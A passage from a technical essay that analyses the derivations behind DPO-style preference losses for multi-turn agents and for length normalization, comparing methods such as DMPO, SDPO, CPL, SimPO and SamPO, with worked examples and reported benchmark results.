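$$\sum_{t=i}^{j-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_{t=i}^{j-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V^*(s_j)-V^*(s_i)$$

A comparison of two segments therefore contains four boundary values. The two starting values cancel if both segments begin in the same state, and the two end values are zero if both segments run to the end of the answer.

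In the printer example, suppose the loss scores only the second turn. The right fix then gets 0.566 after asking and 0.675 after guessing, although the conversation that starts with asking is better by one point. The difference is too low by 1.109, the same amount as for the toast and the burn advice, because the second turns alone are answers to two different prompts. If the loss scores only the first turn, asking gets 1.109 more than guessing whatever happens next, even if the assistant asks and then proposes the wrong fix in one conversation, and guesses and then proposes the right one in the other.

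When a loss picks out scattered tokens, each unbroken run of them leaves its own two boundary values. It is easier to look at what the loss skips. For two complete answers to one prompt,

$$\text{true reward gap}=\text{log-ratio gap on scored tokens}+\text{log-ratio gap on skipped tokens}$$

with both log-ratio gaps multiplied by beta. Skipping a token is harmless if the optimal policy gives it the same probability as the reference model does, which might be true of punctuation or boilerplate. It also does no harm if the skipped log-ratios add up to the same total in both answers. Truncation falls under the same rule: if software cuts a long answer off at a length limit, the value of the unfinished text remains in the comparison.

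*Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses a model trained with DPO to estimate token rewards, so that training can concentrate on key tokens. It assumes that an answer's reward is a linear combination of token rewards. By the identity above, each log-ratio combines a token's reward with the change in state value, so it is an advantage. Selecting the tokens with the largest log-ratios in magnitude omits the smallest terms, but the sum of hundreds of small terms can still be substantial.

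### Luck in the replies of tools and users

Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what happens when something other than the model writes part of the conversation. In each of H rounds, the model takes an action a_h, such as a piece of reasoning followed by code, and receives an observation o_h, such as the output of the code. The model can't choose the observation, so the action value before the last round is an average, the expected value of the next state. Summing the identity over all the rounds gives

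$$u=\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h\mid s_h)}+V^*(s_1)+\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}\Big[V^*(s_{h+1})-\mathbb{E}_{o_h}V^*(s_{h+1})\Big]$$

where u is the reward for the whole conversation. The last sum measures luck: how much better the replies turned out than the model could have expected. It does not cancel between two conversations, even if they start from the same prompt. Xiong and colleagues show that with a probability of at least 0.9, its size is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the individual terms.

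Suppose the printer assistant always asks for the model number. Half of the users read it correctly, which leads to the state worth 1.434, and half misread it, which leads to the state worth 0.325. In both cases the assistant then proposes the best available fix, for rewards of 2 and 1. The first-turn log-ratios are identical because the assistant took the same action, so the implicit rewards differ only by 0.566 − 0.675, or −0.109. The actual rewards differ by 1, and the luck term accounts for the missing 1.109. If judges look at the outcome, leaving this term out moves even an optimal policy away from the optimum, as it did with the toast and the burn advice.

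One shortcut to the loss hides this problem by treating the whole conversation as one answer and inserting its probability into the DPO formula. Replies to the model have the same probabilities under the policy and the reference model, so they cancel in each log-ratio, leaving only the model's own turns. But the shortcut assumes that the optimal policy can multiply the probability of every conversation by exp(u/β), including conversations that went well by chance, and no policy has that control over a user. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) uses this shortcut for an agent that searches the web and writes code, though it runs the language models behind the tools at temperature zero, which removes one source of randomness.

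A code interpreter returns the same output for the same code, so the luck term is zero in most mathematical tool use. Xiong and colleagues use the simple sum of log-ratios there and call the method M-DPO. The printed formula appears to reverse the chosen and rejected conversations, in which case an implementation would need to swap them. Their iterative training framework raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Gemma 1.1 7B model from 77.5% to 83.9% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH benchmark. These gains support the loss in the deterministic case but don't test the luck term. For chats with people, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a separate value network and using its estimate of the luck term as a margin in the loss, which removes much of DPO's simplicity.

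### Judges who compare decisions

All of these residual terms come from the assumption that judges compare total rewards. By the token identity, the scaled log-ratio exactly equals the action value minus the state value at every state, wherever a segment starts or stops and whatever the replies are. If judges instead compare the quality of the decisions in two segments, as in the regret model introduced earlier, the sum of log-ratios is the correct quantity to use in the loss.

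For segments without randomness, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* defines regret as

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_{t\in\sigma} r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

In the regret model, the boundary values are part of what people judge. One example compares two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The scrape costs some reward, so the first clip has the higher total, but most people would presumably prefer the second. The regret model also ranks the second clip higher, because the first car's prospects got much worse and the second car's got much better. When outcomes depend partly on chance, regret is instead defined as the sum of V* − Q* over the segment, which removes the effect of luck, so buying a lottery ticket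 counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (CPL), turned this model into a training loss. They reward randomness in the policy instead of penalizing drift from a reference model, so the advantage equals a coefficient α times log π*, and for a pair of segments σ⁺ and σ⁻ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{\sigma^+}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)-\sum_{\sigma^-}\gamma^t\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

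The discount factor γ gives later steps less weight. The segments may start in different states because there is no return, so no starting value has to cancel. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is the special case in which both segments start in the same state and each is a single action, the whole answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the starting value then cancels from the difference in regret. More recently, *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) started from CPL's regret model.

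Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, comparing segments of 64 steps. With one comparison per segment and direct access to the robot's state, CPL outperformed earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When learning from images, it ran 1.6 times as fast as a method that learns a reward first and used less than a quarter of the parameters. But the labels came from a trained expert's estimates of advantage, so they followed the regret model by construction.

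The results with human labels were mixed. On a hopping robot, CPL scored 109.1 against 88.6 for the reward-learning method, but on one of the walking datasets it scored 48.3 against 71.6. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single person who labeled the walking data followed fixed rules that don't match regret. If so, CPL did worse there because it wrongly assumed that the labels reflected regret.

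### DMPO's single constant

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from the claim that the partition function cannot cancel over several turns, because it depends on the current state. Their argument applies the single-turn formula to each turn:

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+\beta\log Z(s_t)$$

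Summing this over a conversation leaves one constant for every state along the way, and two different conversations pass through different states. But the formula describes a policy that ignores the effect of its action on later turns. For a policy that plans ahead, the action value replaces the immediate reward, and the constants telescope. If rewards and penalties have the same discount γ per turn, beta times the log-ratio equals r + γV*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t), and the sum still telescopes when turn t is weighted by γ^t. Shi and colleagues define the next state as a function of the current state and action, so their environment is deterministic and the constants cancel. Their claim does hold when replies are random.

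Their method, DMPO, replaces the penalty for drift with a penalty on the occupancy measure d^π(s, a). This is the discounted share of all turns in which a policy is in state s and takes action a. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi}}\big[r(s,a)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi}\,\|\,d^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

If the occupancy measure could be any distribution, the optimum would be proportional to d^ref(s, a) exp(r(s, a)/β), with a single Z for all states. Each turn's reward would then contain the same constant, β log Z. Longer conversations include this constant more times, so it still cancels only between conversations of equal length. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's discounted reward by the sum of its discount factors, (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

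This length normalization removes Z, but it also changes what the judges are assumed to compare, from the total reward to the average reward per turn. An extra turn with a positive but below-average reward raises a conversation's total but lowers its average.

The loss follows from one more observation. A state contains the entire history, so its probability is a product of all earlier actions and replies. The replies cancel in the ratio to the reference model, which leaves the log-ratios of every turn up to the current one. Collecting terms gives turn t of a conversation with T turns a weight of φ(t, T). If ℓ_t is the log-ratio at turn t, and τ_w and τ_l are the chosen and the rejected conversation, the loss is

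$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(S(\tau_w)-S(\tau_l)\big),\qquad S(\tau)=\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(t,T)\,\ell_t$$

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

With a γ of 0.9 and five turns, the weights are 1, 0.76, 0.54, 0.34 and 0.16. When γ is zero, only the first turn has nonzero weight.

The weak point is the assumption that the occupancy measure could be any distribution. Every printer conversation has one first turn and one second turn, so with almost no discounting, each kind makes up half of all turns. Only second turns earn rewards in the example, and the formula for the optimum would make them 74% of all turns, which no policy can achieve. Shi and colleagues concede that the optimum may not be attainable, because each state includes the previous one, and describe the loss as a good approximation.

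The loss has a better justification than this if both conversations have the same length and the replies are deterministic. For a fixed length T, the occupancy penalty equals the ordinary log-ratios weighted by φ(t, T), so it is a drift penalty with coefficient βφ(t, T) and is stricter in early turns. The telescoping argument still works when beta changes from turn to turn, and it gives the DMPO loss from an optimum that a policy can reach. But when the lengths differ, which is the case the normalization was added to handle, a second turn that both conversations share has two different weights, so no single penalty of this kind produces the loss.

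### SDPO's equal segments

In *SDPO*, Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025) criticize DMPO and an earlier method, ETO, from *Trial and Error* (2024). ETO lets an agent attempt tasks, pairs its failures with successes, and applies the DPO loss to entire trajectories. Ma and colleagues object that this extension has no formal guarantee, but the token identity provides one in a deterministic environment. ETO's loss, a plain sum of log-ratios, is the same as M-DPO's.

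They also say that DMPO discounts twice, because the occupancy measure already contains γ^t. That seems to be a mistake, since the factor appears in both the policy's occupancy measure and the reference model's, and so cancels in their ratio. Whether judges discount later rewards is a separate assumption. Their complaint that DMPO normalizes for length without justification is fair.

Two further objections concern the data. If a conversation fails because of one bad turn, a loss over the whole conversation also lowers the probability of the good turns. *Trial and Error* notes the same limitation in ETO, which treats a failed attempt as wrong from the first action. The second objection is that a successful conversation started from scratch may have succeeded only because the other party behaved differently. This effect corresponds to the luck term in Xiong and colleagues' derivation.

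SDPO constructs its pairs as follows:

1. GPT-4o finds the turn where a low-scoring conversation went wrong.
2. The agent continues five times from the history before that turn, and the best continuation becomes the positive example if it beats the original.
3. GPT-4o picks the segment of the positive example that made the difference.
4. A segment of equal length from the original conversation becomes the negative example.

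Restarting at the error gives the other party less opportunity to affect the outcome, but choosing the best of five continuations still favors those in which the other party happened to cooperate.

For the loss, Ma and colleagues keep DMPO's occupancy objective and use segments of equal length, so that both sides contain the same number of constants. They give every turn in the segment a weight of one, which doesn't follow from their occupancy formula. The occupancy ratio at each turn contains the log-ratios of that turn and all earlier turns in the segment, so a sum over a three-turn segment counts the first turn three times, the second twice and the third once.

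Uniform weights follow from the token identity. Both segments start in the same state, so the starting values cancel regardless of length, but the end values remain unless the conversations end there. In 845 of SDPO's 1,019 pairs, the selection cut at least two turns from the end. This may matter little if GPT-4o chose the segments well. Once two parties have struck a deal and only pleasantries remain, the value of the last scored state is close to the final reward, so the segment comparison is nearly right. Its accuracy depends on how much the unscored turns could still have changed the reward, not on whether the segments have equal lengths.

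If judges compare total rewards, an agent cannot learn when to end a conversation from pairs of equally long segments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* points out that adding a constant to the reward of every step leaves all comparisons of total reward between such segments unchanged, yet can reverse the optimal policy. An agent that loses a point per step hurries to its goal, while one that gains a point per step avoids reaching it.

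### What happened when agents trained on these losses

Shi and colleagues compared DPO with DMPO on three simulated tasks: shopping in WebShop, school science experiments in ScienceWorld and household chores in ALFWorld. They used expert trajectories as the chosen examples and the models' own trajectories, which included repeated actions and meaningless words, as the rejected ones. The scores are average rewards between 0 and 1 over three random seeds, and "unseen" marks tasks that differ from the training tasks.

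| Task | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, DMPO | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO did better in eight of the ten comparisons, though some of the gains are about the size of the variation between seeds. Its one clear loss, with Llama on the seen ALFWorld tasks (0.433 against 0.474), is also the largest difference in the table.

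In a test more relevant to the theoretical dispute, Shi and colleagues sorted the rejected ScienceWorld trajectories into three groups by maximum length, with equally many pairs in each. As the rejected trajectories got longer, the DPO-trained model's performance fell rapidly, while the DMPO-trained model's stayed fairly stable. They attribute this to length normalization. However, DMPO also gives late turns less weight, which would help if the repeated actions and meaningless words tend to come late. On WebShop, a smaller γ worked best with noisy data and a larger one with clean data, which fits this explanation. Testing a version with DMPO's early emphasis but no length normalization could have separated the two effects.

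With cleaner rejected trajectories, DMPO scored 0.701 on WebShop and ETO scored 0.698, which is within the noise. On the seen ScienceWorld tasks, DMPO scored 0.724 and ETO scored 0.685. But ETO also gathers new data over several rounds of exploration, so the methods differed in more than their loss.

In *DiaTool-DPO*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried a version of DMPO's weighting on assistants that must ask for missing details before calling a tool. With the weighting alone, the score for asking suitable questions fell from 0.806 to 0.778, and the score for declining requests that no tool could serve stayed at 0.870. Jung and colleagues point out that their benchmark supplies a correct history at every turn, so early mistakes can't build up and early turns deserve no special emphasis.

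They also noticed that the total of DMPO's weights grows with the number of turns, so the weights do not give an average. With almost no discounting, the total is 3 for a five-turn conversation and 5.5 for a ten-turn one. Dividing by this total raised the question-asking score from 0.778 to 0.833, and from 0.778 to 0.917 in versions that also included a fixed margin. These scores all come from a single run.

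Ma and colleagues evaluated SDPO on SOTOPIA, where two agents negotiate, cooperate or compete and GPT-4o rates how well each reached its goal (0 to 10) and how their relationship fared (−5 to 5). Averaged over both ratings and three conversation partners, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B model scored 5.16 before preference training. DPO on single turns raised this to 5.34, DMPO to 5.43, ETO to 5.45 and SDPO to 5.63.

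ETO and DMPO used the same training data, so comparing them is a fair test of the loss. Their scores were nearly equal, so DMPO's occupancy penalty and normalization made no visible difference here. SDPO's lead is harder to attribute to its loss, because its positive examples started at the error instead of the beginning, and GPT-4o helped select the training segments and also rated the results. Each figure also comes from one test run.

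An ablation with different segment lengths tells more about the loss. These are the ratings when the trained agent talked to a copy of itself:

| Turns from the rejected side | Turns from the chosen side | Goal | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 3.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 3.60 |
| Equal, length picked by GPT-4o | Equal, length picked by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 3.69 |
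| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 1 | collapsed | collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | collapsed | collapsed |
| All after the error | All after the error | 8.19 | 3.34 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the poor results of unequal segments to the constants that don't cancel. Stopping early seems to matter too. The comparisons in the last row have unequal lengths but run to the end of the conversation, where no end values remain, and they did better than any of the unequal segments that stop early. The collapses may have a simpler cause, since a loss with more rejected than chosen turns lowers the probability of more text than it raises. Equal segments of three turns still did better than the complete remainders, perhaps because they contain fewer irrelevant turns and depend less on luck.

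Truong and colleagues go further and compare single actions taken in different states. They match each step of a successful trajectory with a similar step of a failed one, based on the action, the tool and the contents of the agent's memory, and apply a DPO loss to each pair. The loss omits the difference between the two state values, which should be small if the matched states are alike. Even without this term, adding these comparisons to a DPO loss on whole trajectories raised accuracy from 61.6% to 76.0% on the question-answering benchmark Bamboogle and from 21.3% to 36.2% on GAIA, a test of general assistants. The ablation does not show how much the matching contributed, because no version paired steps at random or estimated the state values.

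## What dividing by response length does to the derivation

Models trained with DPO tend to write long answers, and a common remedy is to divide each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens. In single-turn DPO, Z(x) does not cause the length problem, because two answers to the same prompt share the same constant Z(x) whatever their lengths. DMPO and SDPO, by contrast, both link unequal lengths to constants that do not cancel.

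Length enters through the log-ratio, which is a sum over tokens:

$$s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens. A small gain per token adds up over a long answer:

| Answer | Tokens | Gain per token | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 |
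| Long | 300 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.01 |

With a beta of 1, DPO predicts that judges prefer the long answer 73% of the time, although training raised the average log-probability per token twice as much for the short answer. Dividing each answer's implicit reward by its length ranks the short answer higher.

The sum is still correct if the policy in the table is the optimum of the original objective. In that case the long answer has the higher reward by one point, and averaging reverses the true order. The sum can cause problems when a policy is fit to a limited dataset. If most chosen responses are longer than the rejected ones, a small gain on every token fits many of the labels, whatever the answers say. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, averages for this reason, arguing that the summed reward gap "partly reflects length rather than quality." *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*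 (2026) describes an extreme case with 447 style pairs. The rejected responses lack the numbers, dates and section references of the chosen ones, and without normalization a model could have learned the pairs from length alone.

### Scores with and without a reference model

Some methods drop the reference model and score an answer by its log-probability. Every token's log-probability is negative or zero, so longer answers usually have lower scores. At an average of −1 per token, a 100-token answer scores −100 and a 300-token answer scores −300. Training on this score can still produce a model that writes long answers. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) explain in *SimPO* that when the chosen response is the longer one, the policy has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to overcome their lower scores.

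With a reference model, most of this handicap cancels, because both models give long answers low probabilities. When training starts from the reference model, every log-ratio is initially zero, so the score favors neither length. Later, the score favors long answers if the average log-ratio per token is positive and short answers if it is negative. At +0.01 per token, the short answer scores 1 and the long one scores 3, while at −0.01 they score −1 and −3. DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely, so a negative average is a real possibility.

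Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive the score without a reference model from an objective that rewards randomness (entropy) instead of penalizing drift. If α is the weight of the entropy bonus, the optimum gives

$$r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi^*(y\mid x)+\alpha\log Z(x),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

This Z(x) also cancels between two answers to one prompt, even if their lengths differ. But it contains no reference probabilities, so it grows with the number of possible answers. Suppose all rewards are zero, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and answers may have up to 300 tokens. Almost all possible answers then have the maximum length, so the optimal policy writes 300-token answers 99.998% of the time, and log Z(x) is about 3,246. Çağatan and Akgün note that a model trained by reinforcement learning can raise the entropy term by writing more, so they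 divide that term by length to prevent this. In DPO, Z(x) is an average over the reference model's answers, so it does not grow with the number of possible answers.

### Length-normalized DPO and SimPO

Length-normalized DPO keeps the reference model and replaces the sum with an average:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\frac{s(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{s(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right]\right)$$

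Researchers don't always flag the change. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025) do, stating early in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* that "DPO" will mean the length-normalized version from then on.

SimPO averages too, but drops the reference model and adds a target margin γ (unrelated to the discount factor of the previous section):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

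Meng and colleagues chose the average log-probability because it is close to the quantity that guides a model when it generates text. The response with the higher log-ratio in a pair does not necessarily have the higher average log-probability. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs.

The margin γ partly replaces the reference model. DPO's loss also contains a margin when written in terms of the policy's log-probabilities alone. That margin is β times the reference model's log-probability gap between the two answers, so it differs from pair to pair, whereas γ is the same for all pairs. Çağatan and Akgün stress that neither γ nor the division by length follows from their derivation. They call both practical additions, and say the same of length normalization in DPO.

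In the four main training setups of Meng and colleagues, β was 2 or 2.5 and γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6. The ratio γ/β, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.8, is the gap in average per-token log-probability at which the loss assigns the preference a probability of one half.

### Dividing log Z by two lengths

The original derivation gives the difference between two total rewards, from which Z(x) has already disappeared. To get averages out of it, one can assume that judges compare reward per token. Dividing each reward by its answer's length then also divides the constant:

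$$\frac{r(x,y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{r(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}=\beta\left[\frac{s(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{s(y_l)}{|y_l|}+\log Z(x)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

The last term is zero only if the lengths are equal or log Z(x) is zero. If log Z(x) is 3, it contributes 0.03 per token to the 100-token answer and 0.01 per token to the 300-token answer, a difference of 0.02. In the table above, the short answer's average log-ratio was 0.01 higher. Its average reward, divided by beta, is therefore 0.03 higher, and two thirds of that difference comes from the log Z(x) term.

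| Shorter answer | Longer answer | Leftover per token, log Z = 3 | Leftover per token, log Z = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 300 tokens | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 235 tokens | 269 tokens | 0.0016 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The lengths in the third row are the average rejected and chosen lengths in a version of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report these averages in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. The two lengths within a single pair can differ far more than the averages do.

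Whether 0.02 is large depends on the per-token margins a model learns. It is only 2.5% to 17% of SimPO's targets, but those are not measured margins, and they apply to scores without a reference model. In ordinary DPO with a beta of 0.1, a reward difference of one point corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 10, or about 0.05 per token for answers of around 200 tokens. The leftover 0.02 is 40% of that, and it grows as beta shrinks because log Z(x) is the prompt's value divided by beta. With a beta of 0.1, a prompt value of 0.3 gives a log Z(x) of 3, and a value of 3 gives 30.

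The leftover also biases the policy toward short or long answers, depending on the sign of log Z(x). If log Z(x) is positive, the shorter answer's average reward is higher than its average log-ratio alone would imply. The loss omits this bonus, so training compensates by raising the probability of short answers further. If log Z(x) is negative, the bias is toward long answers.

The sign, however, depends on where we set the zero of the reward scale. Adding one point to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change how their totals compare, but it adds 0.01 per token to a 100-token answer and only 0.0033 to a 300-token one. The average reward per token therefore has no definite meaning until we fix the zero. If we choose it so that log Z(x) is zero, the reward equals the implicit reward, and dividing by length leaves no extra term. Length-normalized DPO is then exact for judges who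 compare advantage per token, much as ordinary DPO's formula suits judges who subtract the value of the prompt.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* tries to keep the partition function Z(x) at 1 by penalizing changes in the total probability of the observed responses. Because the probability of a whole response shrinks exponentially with length, the paper uses length-normalized probabilities, each the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. These means do not add up to 1 over all responses, so the penalty does not control the Z(x) in the derivation, though it may well stabilize training.

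Correcting for length with an additive term avoids the problem. R-DPO, one of the baselines used by Meng and colleagues, adds α(|y_w| − |y_l|) to the difference between the implicit rewards. The difference in length then explains part of each preference label, and log Z(x) still cancels because it is not divided by response length.

### A repair, a new objective or a rescaled beta

Researchers disagree about what the division accomplishes. Shi and colleagues present their DMPO derivation as the missing theoretical explanation for SimPO's length normalization, since dividing by length removes the partition function. That holds if every step contributes its own copy of one constant. In single-turn DPO, the whole answer has only one. With a constant of 3:

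| | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | Cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant per answer, summed score | 3 | 3 | yes |
| One constant per answer, averaged score | 0.03 | 0.01 | no |
| One constant per token, summed score | 300 | 900 | no |
| One constant per token, averaged score | 3 | 3 | yes |

Since the values at individual tokens telescope, the division repairs a problem that single-turn DPO doesn't have.

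Huang and colleagues speculate that dividing by length changes the objective, so that training maximizes the average reward per token at the expense of the total reward. Their method, AttentionPO, weights each token by how much attention the model pays to it when judging the two answers. The weights add up to 1, and the loss multiplies them by the answer's length so that their total matches ordinary DPO's. A length-normalized version without this multiplier did worse on two of their three benchmarks.

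Others treat the division as a practical rescaling of β. When both answers have n tokens, length-normalized DPO is exactly ordinary DPO with a coefficient of β/n. A β of 20 then acts like 0.2 for two 100-token answers and like 0.067 for two 300-token answers. Huang and colleagues raised β from 0.005 to 2 for their normalized version, a factor of 400, which is close to the average answer length of about 360 tokens in that dataset. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, match the two coefficients at the mean length in their theoretical analysis, but caution that matching them numerically does not make the drift penalties equal. For the same reason, *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* warns that its margins are on a different scale from those of sequence-level analyses.

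This view has an exact derivation even for unequal lengths, if the objective keeps the total reward and divides only the drift penalty:

$$\max_\pi\;\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)-\sum_y\frac{\beta}{|y|}\left[\pi(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\pi(y\mid x)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

The bracket is never negative, and it is zero only when the two models give the answer the same probability. If every answer had the same weight, the last two terms would add up to zero and leave the ordinary KL divergence. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each answer's probability equals a common number λ(x), which makes the probabilities sum to 1:

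$$r(x,y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda(x)$$

The number λ(x) replaces beta log Z(x). It depends only on the prompt and isn't divided by length, so it cancels. The result is the length-normalized loss with no leftover term, derived for judges who compare total rewards. The loss therefore doesn't require assuming that judges compare average rewards, contrary to what Huang and colleagues suggest. *DPO Unchained* (2025) likewise fits length normalization into a theory of human choice without changing the theory.

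Dividing by response length weakens the penalty on long answers, so their probabilities move further from the reference model's in both directions. The optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(|y|(r − λ)/β). With a β of 200, a reward one point above λ makes a 100-token answer 1.65 times as likely and a 300-token answer 4.48 times as likely. A reward one point below λ divides their probabilities by the same factors.

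Khorasani and colleagues give a separate argument for averaging, which applies even when the two answers in a pair have equal lengths. Their method learns a scale for each prompt that reflects how noisy its comparisons are. They construct two prompts with the same margins, average log-ratios per token and mean answer length, but at one prompt the lengths vary more from pair to pair. With summed log-ratios, the method assigns that prompt a larger scale, as if its labels were noisier. With averaged log-ratios, both prompts get the same scale, and log Z(x) still cancels because the lengths within each pair are equal.

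### How length enters the gradient

Two 2024 papers trace DPO's wordiness to its gradient. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and obtain

$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right|\Big/\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right|=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}$$

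The DPO loss has a larger derivative with respect to the probability of the less likely response, and longer responses are usually less likely. By this argument, if the chosen response is longer, DPO mainly raises its probability. If the rejected response is longer, DPO mainly lowers the rejected response's probability, which doesn't necessarily make the shorter chosen response more likely. Over many pairs, the model learns to write longer responses.

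The argument assumes that the longer answer is less likely, which is common but not guaranteed. For example, 300 predictable tokens with a log-probability of −0.3 each (−90 in total) are more likely than 100 surprising tokens at −1 each (−100 in total).

A more serious problem is that training changes the model's parameters, not the probabilities directly. A parameter's effect on a response's probability equals that probability times the parameter's effect on the log-probability. Multiplying the two derivatives by π(y_w) and π(y_l) respectively cancels the ratio exactly, so the two log-probability gradients get equal weight. For a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100, with each token having a log-probability of −1, Liu and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of e²⁰⁰, but the ratio of the weights in the actual update is 1. Their formula therefore doesn't show that DPO favors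 longer responses.

Their method, LD-DPO, does not depend on that argument. It counts tokens in full up to the length of the shorter answer and raises the probability of each later token to a power α between 0 and 1. If the reference model's probabilities are adjusted in the same way, the long answer in the first table scores 1 + 2α instead of 3, so it scores lower than the short answer when α is below 0.5. At α = 1 the method is ordinary DPO. At α = 0 it cuts the longer answer off at the length of the shorter one, so the comparison still includes the value of the unfinished text. The method works best if the later tokens are mostly padding, because it discounts a crucial conclusion as heavily as a redundant one.

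Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, start from the sum over tokens. They argue that DPO overestimates the reward gap when the chosen response is longer and underestimates it when the chosen response is shorter. This requires the log-ratios of both answers to be positive on average, as a calculation of s(y_w) − s(y_l) shows:

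| Chosen, per token | Rejected, per token | Chosen 300 tokens, rejected 100 | Chosen 100 tokens, rejected 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | +0.01 | 5 | −1 |
| +0.01 | −0.01 | 4 | 4 |
| −0.01 | −0.02 | −1 | 5 |

When training raises the log-probability of the chosen response as much as it lowers that of the rejected one, it doesn't matter which is longer. The bias reverses when both responses become less likely.

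Lu and colleagues add that pairs with overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient, but the weight in DPO's gradient falls as the estimated gap grows. With a beta of 0.1, the pair with the long chosen response in the first row has a weight of 0.38, and the other pair has a weight of 0.52. The number of token gradients that DPO adds up does grow with length, as Meng and colleagues also point out. A 300-token answer contributes three times as much as a 100-token one if the token gradients all point in the same direction, and about 1.7 times as much if their directions are unrelated. Dividing by length makes the contributions equal in the first case, but in the second it gives the short answer about 1.7 times the influence of the long one.

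Lu and colleagues' remedy, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one has and sums their log-ratios. In the first table's example, the short answer keeps its score of 2 and the long one scores 1 on average. The expected gap between the scores is the difference between the answers' average log-ratios per token, multiplied by the shorter length, so SamPO resembles length-normalized DPO with a different beta for each pair, plus sampling noise. Lu and colleagues also considered multiplying the averages by the mean of the two lengths, but preferred sampling because averaging removes the variation among tokens.

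## Experiments that compare answers to different prompts

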